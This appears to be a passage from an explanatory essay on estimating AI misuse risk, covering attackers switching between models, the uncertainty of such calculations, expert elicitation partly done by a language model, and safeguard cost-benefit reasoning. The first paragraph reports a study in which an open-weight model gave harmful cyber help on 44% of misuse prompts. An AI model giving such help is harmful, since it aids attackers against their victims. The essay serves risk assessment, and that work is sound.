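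An attacker who finds one model too hard to break can switch to another. FAR.AI describes a race in which attackers keep trying models until they give up, get caught or find one that complies. When Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to six models, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) gave harmful help on 44% of them, while the two best closed models did so on less than 1%. Stronger safeguards on one model reduce that model's misuse, but they reduce total harm only to the extent that the alternatives are less capable or harder to use. A developer should therefore estimate how much harm its model enables beyond what attackers could already do. Anthropic takes this approach in its score for capability gain.

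### False precision

Critics can object that these calculations make guesses look like measurements. Nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a model next year, and multiplying a guess at that number by a carefully measured success rate gives a result no more certain than the guess. Murray and colleagues note that attackers do not publish their failures, victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic.

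The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to estimate the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small businesses, but some had trouble doing so. One gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI, apparently having ignored that level. Another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was. For the other eight scenarios, a language model supplied the estimates by playing five different experts, and one human specialist reviewed them. In the ransomware scenario, which both the human experts and the model estimated, the humans sometimes predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model did.

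The output can be misleading. For example, the calculations suggest that current AI makes espionage by states less damaging. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. But part of the apparent benefit came from the language model's uncertainty ranges, which were narrower than those in the estimate without AI. The narrower ranges excluded some of the most extreme losses and so lowered the average.

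Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They argue that publishing the figures lets other experts see where they disagree and improve the estimates together. The espionage result supports this argument, because a reader can trace it to a particular input and challenge it. If the report had only rated the risk "low" with and without AI, nobody could have found the problem. Two analysts can also agree that a risk is "moderate" when one expects five attackers a year and the other expects 500. Writing down ranges will reveal their disagreement.

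This reply justifies reporting a range, but not a single figure such as the $44,000 in the example above. A company that reports only that figure reveals little more about its assumptions than one that reports "moderate". The objection also remains strong for decisions that depend on the absolute level of risk, such as whether a model is safe enough to release.

Comparing the risk of two versions of a system is more robust than estimating the absolute risk of either, because the number of attackers cancels out if both versions face the same ones. In the invoice example, lowering p from 0.3% to 0.1% cuts the expected loss by about two-thirds, whether there are five attackers or 500, as long as the other inputs stay the same.

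The company can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose a safeguard would lower p in this way and cost $30,000 a year. With the other inputs at their middle values, it would prevent an expected loss of about $578 per attacker, so it pays for itself if there are at least 52 attackers a year. The company then has to judge only whether the number of attackers is likely to be above or below 52.
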